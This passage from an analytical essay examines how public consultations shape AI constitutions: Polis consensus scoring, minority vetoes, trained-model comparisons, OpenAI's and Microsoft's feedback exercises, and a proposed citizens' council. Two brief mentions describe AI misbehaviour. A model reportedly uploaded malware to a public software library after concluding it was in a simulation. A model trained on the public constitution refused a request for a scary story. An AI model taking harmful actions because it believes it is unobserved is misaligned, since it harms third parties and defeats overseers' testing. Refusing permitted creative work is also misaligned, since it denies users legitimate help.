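with one term for each opinion group. Each term is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. The score is 0 if nobody in at least one group agrees, and 1 if everybody in every group does. Huang and colleagues chose it partly to guard against the "tyranny of the majority".

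Suppose group A contains 75% of participants and group B the other 25%.

| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Support overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 40% | 81% | 0.38 |
| Second | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Third | 100% | 70% | 92.5% | 0.70 |
| Fourth | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0.77 |

A simple vote count would rank the first statement above the second. Group-aware consensus reverses the order because most of group B does not support the first. Halving the support in either group halves the score, so the smaller group has as much influence as the larger one.

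The lowest-scoring statement included in the constitution scored 0.723. The third statement would have fallen below that, although more than 90% of participants agree with it. Even if group A is unanimous, 28% of group B, or only 7% of all participants, can keep a statement out. This is close to Calhoun's concurrent majority, except that a clustering program determines which groups get a veto.

*Community by Design* (2025) says that the formula captures a crucial goal but calls it "largely ad hoc". One weakness is that scores fall as the number of groups rises, even if nobody changes their mind. If 90% of every group supports a statement, it scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three, 0.66 with four and 0.59 with five. With a fixed cut-off of 0.723, it would pass with three groups and fail with four.

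Taking a set number of ideas from the top of the list, as the team did, avoids this problem, but the ranking still depends on how the software divides people into groups. Suppose one statement has 95% support in A and 75% in B, while another has 80% and 90%. The second wins by 0.72 to 0.71. If the software splits A into two halves with identical opinions, the first wins by 0.68 to 0.58, because A's opinion now counts twice.

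### Minorities inside a larger group

The formula protects only the groups that the software finds. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 raters always objected to a certain kind of remark about an ethnic group. Suppose a proposed principle would allow such remarks and the other 80 raters all support it. If the 20 objectors all belong to group B, only five of its 25 members agree, and the principle scores 0.20. If they all belong to group A, 55 of its 75 members agree, and the principle scores 0.73, which is high enough to enter the constitution.

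Polis groups people by their votes on all the statements together. A minority that agrees with its neighbours about most things, and differs only on the question that affects it most, will probably end up inside a larger group. If the minority is 5% of the population and belongs to group A, its unanimous opposition lowers a statement's score only from 1 to 0.93.

Few members of a small minority will see a given statement. The 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each, so a community that made up 2% of participants would have cast around three votes on a typical statement. The survey company's tools could not balance the sample by race. Huang and colleagues also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, both for privacy and because they did not want to claim to speak for anyone. Those concerns are reasonable, but without that breakdown the published results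 cannot show whether a particular minority objected to a principle that passed.

### Bland principles and open disputes

Group-aware consensus would settle only part of the 60/40 example. Suppose the software puts the 60 and the 40 in separate groups. A principle allowing blunt jokes about religion would score 0 because none of the 40 support it, and a principle forbidding them would score 0 because none of the 60 do. A principle preferring a gentle joke to a refusal would score 1 because all 100 people support it. The constitution would therefore discourage refusals but would not address the choice between blunt and gentle jokes. The model's earlier training or its reading of some broader principle would determine which joke it tells.

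The wording of the statements can change this. If participants voted on whether each response was acceptable, as in the Malaysian study, the gentle joke could score 1 and the other two responses 0.

The real constitution also leaves disputes unresolved. One opening statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won consensus between the groups, so the constitution includes neither. The team had tagged eight of its opening statements as potentially controversial, and only the one against endorsing conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart among the final 75 principles. A proposal to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities is missing. Any group can block a principle under this rule, so a minority that wants special protection has to persuade most of the majority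 first.

The principles that passed include instructions to choose the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities". People with opposed views can all support these because each person can read them according to their own idea of what is acceptable. The principles don't specify whose idea a model should apply.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public input could overcome partisan divides. That may be too hopeful, since people who agree that a model should be fair can still disagree about what a fair answer on abortion is. The researchers acknowledge that general principles may not specify behaviour well enough. Polis may also make people seem to agree more than they do. Gelauff calculates that its standard formula for choosing which statement to show next gives a statement with ten agreements 121 times the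 priority of a similar one with ten disagreements.

### How the trained models differed

To test the effect of the public's principles, the team trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The two models had the same design, data and training settings.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
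| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into scores. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels the last row harmlessness in the text but harmfulness in the table. If the text is right, raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution very slightly more harmless. The two models were practically equal in ability and helpfulness.

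The clearest improvement was in social bias. The Bias Benchmark for QA tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the given information is not enough to answer a question. The public model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions, including age, religion and race, and the drop was comparatively large for disability. This fits the public's emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. But the team reports only one trained model for each constitution, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. The two constitutions also differ in length, style and repetition, any of which could have contributed.

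On a test built from American opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial model, which may not resemble any of them. Public input therefore does not necessarily make a model's opinions more like the public's. Both models reflected liberal opinions better than conservative ones, and changing the constitution did not measurably affect that gap.

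A model can apply a principle very literally. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, apparently because one of its principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". Participants who supported it may have been thinking of threatening behaviour rather than scary fiction. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to take a position.

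### Decisions left to the researchers

Huang and colleagues are open about how many decisions they made themselves. The table lists some that could have changed the constitution.

| Decision | What the team chose | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | People who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it | Leaves out people with little exposure to the technology |
| Opening statements | 21, of which seven drew on Anthropic's own constitution | Influences what participants think they can propose |
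| Moderation | Excluded demands that training on principles could not meet, such as reporting illegal activity | Limits the public to questions the method can handle |
| Length | 95 ideas | A shorter list would have required more consensus |
| Merging | Researchers combined similar statements by hand | Changes how often an idea comes up in training |
| Weights | Every principle counts equally | Ignores how much people care about each one |

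The screening required participants to have both read about systems like ChatGPT and talked about them with friends or family. The team justified this by citing a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, but far fewer may have met both conditions. Pilot tests without the filter had attracted more spam.

Constitutional training draws principles at random, so an idea that appears three times has about three times the influence. The researchers merged similar statements to prevent this, but three of the 75 principles are still nearly identical requests for truthful answers. They also left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. One principle favours going along with a conversation "without filter", while others favour avoiding hateful or harmful content.

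None of these choices looks like an attempt to steer the outcome, and the team published its data so that others could try alternatives. But another team following the same procedure with the same participants could have produced a noticeably different constitution.

### Designs that represent disagreement

A consultation can also aim for a set of statements that covers the range of opinion. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) observes that Polis's main way of combining votes amounts to approval voting, which selects the statements with the most support, so a large group can fill the whole list. The paper considers a stronger standard called justified representation. When n people choose k statements, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement must include at least one person who approves of a statement on the final list.

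This standard is too weak to protect minorities in a constitution. One principle that everybody approves of, such as telling the truth, satisfies it for the whole population, whatever the other 74 principles contain.

Fish and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Generative Social Choice* by letting each statement represent only an equal share of the people. A language model writes the statements and uses each person's survey answers to predict how much they would like them. To choose five statements for 100 people, the method looks for a statement that a group of 20 would rate highly, sets those 20 aside, and repeats this with the rest. In a test on whether chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants said the five statements represented them mostly or perfectly.

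With the 60/40 split, this method could give the majority three statements and the minority two. These would reflect opinion more accurately than a list of things everyone accepts, but they would contradict each other. A developer who trained a model on one of them at random each time would get roughly the 60/40 mixture of jokes that the proportional rule produces. The method also depends on a language model correctly predicting people's views, which may be hardest when those views are unusual.

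The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues (2024) developed at Google DeepMind, instead looks for one statement that a small group can endorse. Participants first write their opinions on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system picks a winner using the Schulze voting method, then invites criticism and produces a revised draft. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

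The Schulze method always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. If the candidates were the three responses from the 60/40 example, it would select the blunt joke. The minority's protection therefore comes from the drafting and criticism, which may produce a compromise that was not among the original options. But a persuasive compromise can hide a disagreement that people would have been right to leave unresolved. Agreement within a small group also does not establish what millions of users want.

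Neither design makes it easier to choose a goal. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) measures consensus, proportional representation and coverage of the range of opinion separately, because a list of opinions can do well on one and badly on another. There is some evidence that people notice the difference. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which participants felt better represented by opinions a social choice method had selected than by those from Polis.

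The Collective Intelligence Project has since developed Community Models, a framework that helps a community write and vote on rules for its own model. This avoids forcing one constitution on everybody, but a majority within the community can still oppress its minorities, as Madison warned would happen if Rhode Island were left to govern itself.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the public's views with the company's existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, so that the researchers could see where participants disagreed with the company's rules.

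Asking people about examples avoids the vagueness of principles like "most acceptable". But it also makes the results depend on which prompts and responses OpenAI selected, and on how one of its models interpreted the rules. The company acknowledges that training on human preferences probably influenced the model's interpretation.

Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, but agreement could have been much lower within a minority. If 90% of participants agreed with the rankings 85% of the time and the other 10% agreed only 35% of the time, the average would still be 80%. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which are subjects on which a minority might most want protection.

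Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. There was good reason for a review, since someone judging a single political message may not consider what happens if a model writes millions of them. But participants never voted on the proposed changes, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the changes reflected what they had meant, so their role was only advisory. The exercise also focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them to future research.

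### Who writes the constitutions in 2026

Anthropic's own staff wrote the constitution it published in January 2026. VICE's *Claude's Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026) names Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, as the main author and lists Joe Carlsmith, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky as contributors. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly accepts that the document is not a constitution "flowing from the governed".

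The 2023 experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the public consultation. The 2026 constitution would be harder to write through public consultation because it runs to 84 pages and explains the reasons for its guidance, whereas the earlier version was a list of separate principles. People can vote on 275 one-line statements, but a long argument may stop making sense if they accept some sentences and reject others.

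Anthropic expects to revise the document. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the document does not specify who must approve a change. He suggests that the company at least promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude model, and to say publicly when it overrules either of them. This would make changes more visible but would not give users a say in them.

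Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026, after five or six months of work. It consulted business leaders and experts in fields such as law, philosophy and linguistics. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the company also held focus groups with members of the public. Anyone can comment on the draft for six weeks, until late October. Microsoft has not yet trained any models on the code and plans to publish a revised version later this year to guide development from 2027.

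An open comment period reaches more people than a panel of invited experts, but respondents choose themselves. They are likely to be better organised and informed than the average user, and a thousand similar comments do not show how many people disagree. Microsoft also decides which comments to act on. OpenAI still describes collective alignment as one of its public feedback mechanisms in *our approach to the model spec*. In each of these cases the public can influence the text but cannot require the company to change anything.

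### A citizens' council

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes giving citizens a more formal role through a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot for two-year terms. After three months of training, they would select three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to offer models trained on one of the three. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would test how models trained on each constitution behaved and could recall the council if the technology changed.

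Council members would have far more time to think than Polis participants, who each cast a few dozen votes on single sentences. They could hear evidence, question experts and consider how principles conflict. They would be chosen by lot, so they would not need to win votes or please a company. Frazier adds in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals.

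The plan faces several objections. The council would select constitutions without drafting them, so its choices would be only as varied as the pool, and few citizens' groups could match the resources of an AI company. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the training materials, which would give the organisations under scrutiny some influence over what the council learns. Under Frazier's plan, CAISI would vet the materials and the council would still make the choice, but an administration that controlled CAISI might use that role to favour its own views.

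A constitution also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told the Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution every time. Harvard Gazette reports that the company's Mythos 5 model uploaded malware to a public software library after wrongly concluding that it was in a simulation. A purchasing rule would therefore have to require tests of what models do, as well as checks on which document their developers used.

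The council would also need its own aggregation rule. A purely random draw of 100 people has a 13% chance of including nobody from a community that makes up 2% of the population. If the members split 60 to 40 and voted on each constitution separately, the 60 could choose all three. Under a proportional rule, the 60 would choose two and the 40 would choose one. But companies could still decide which of the three to adopt, and if they all preferred the majority's constitutions, the minority's choice would not govern any model.
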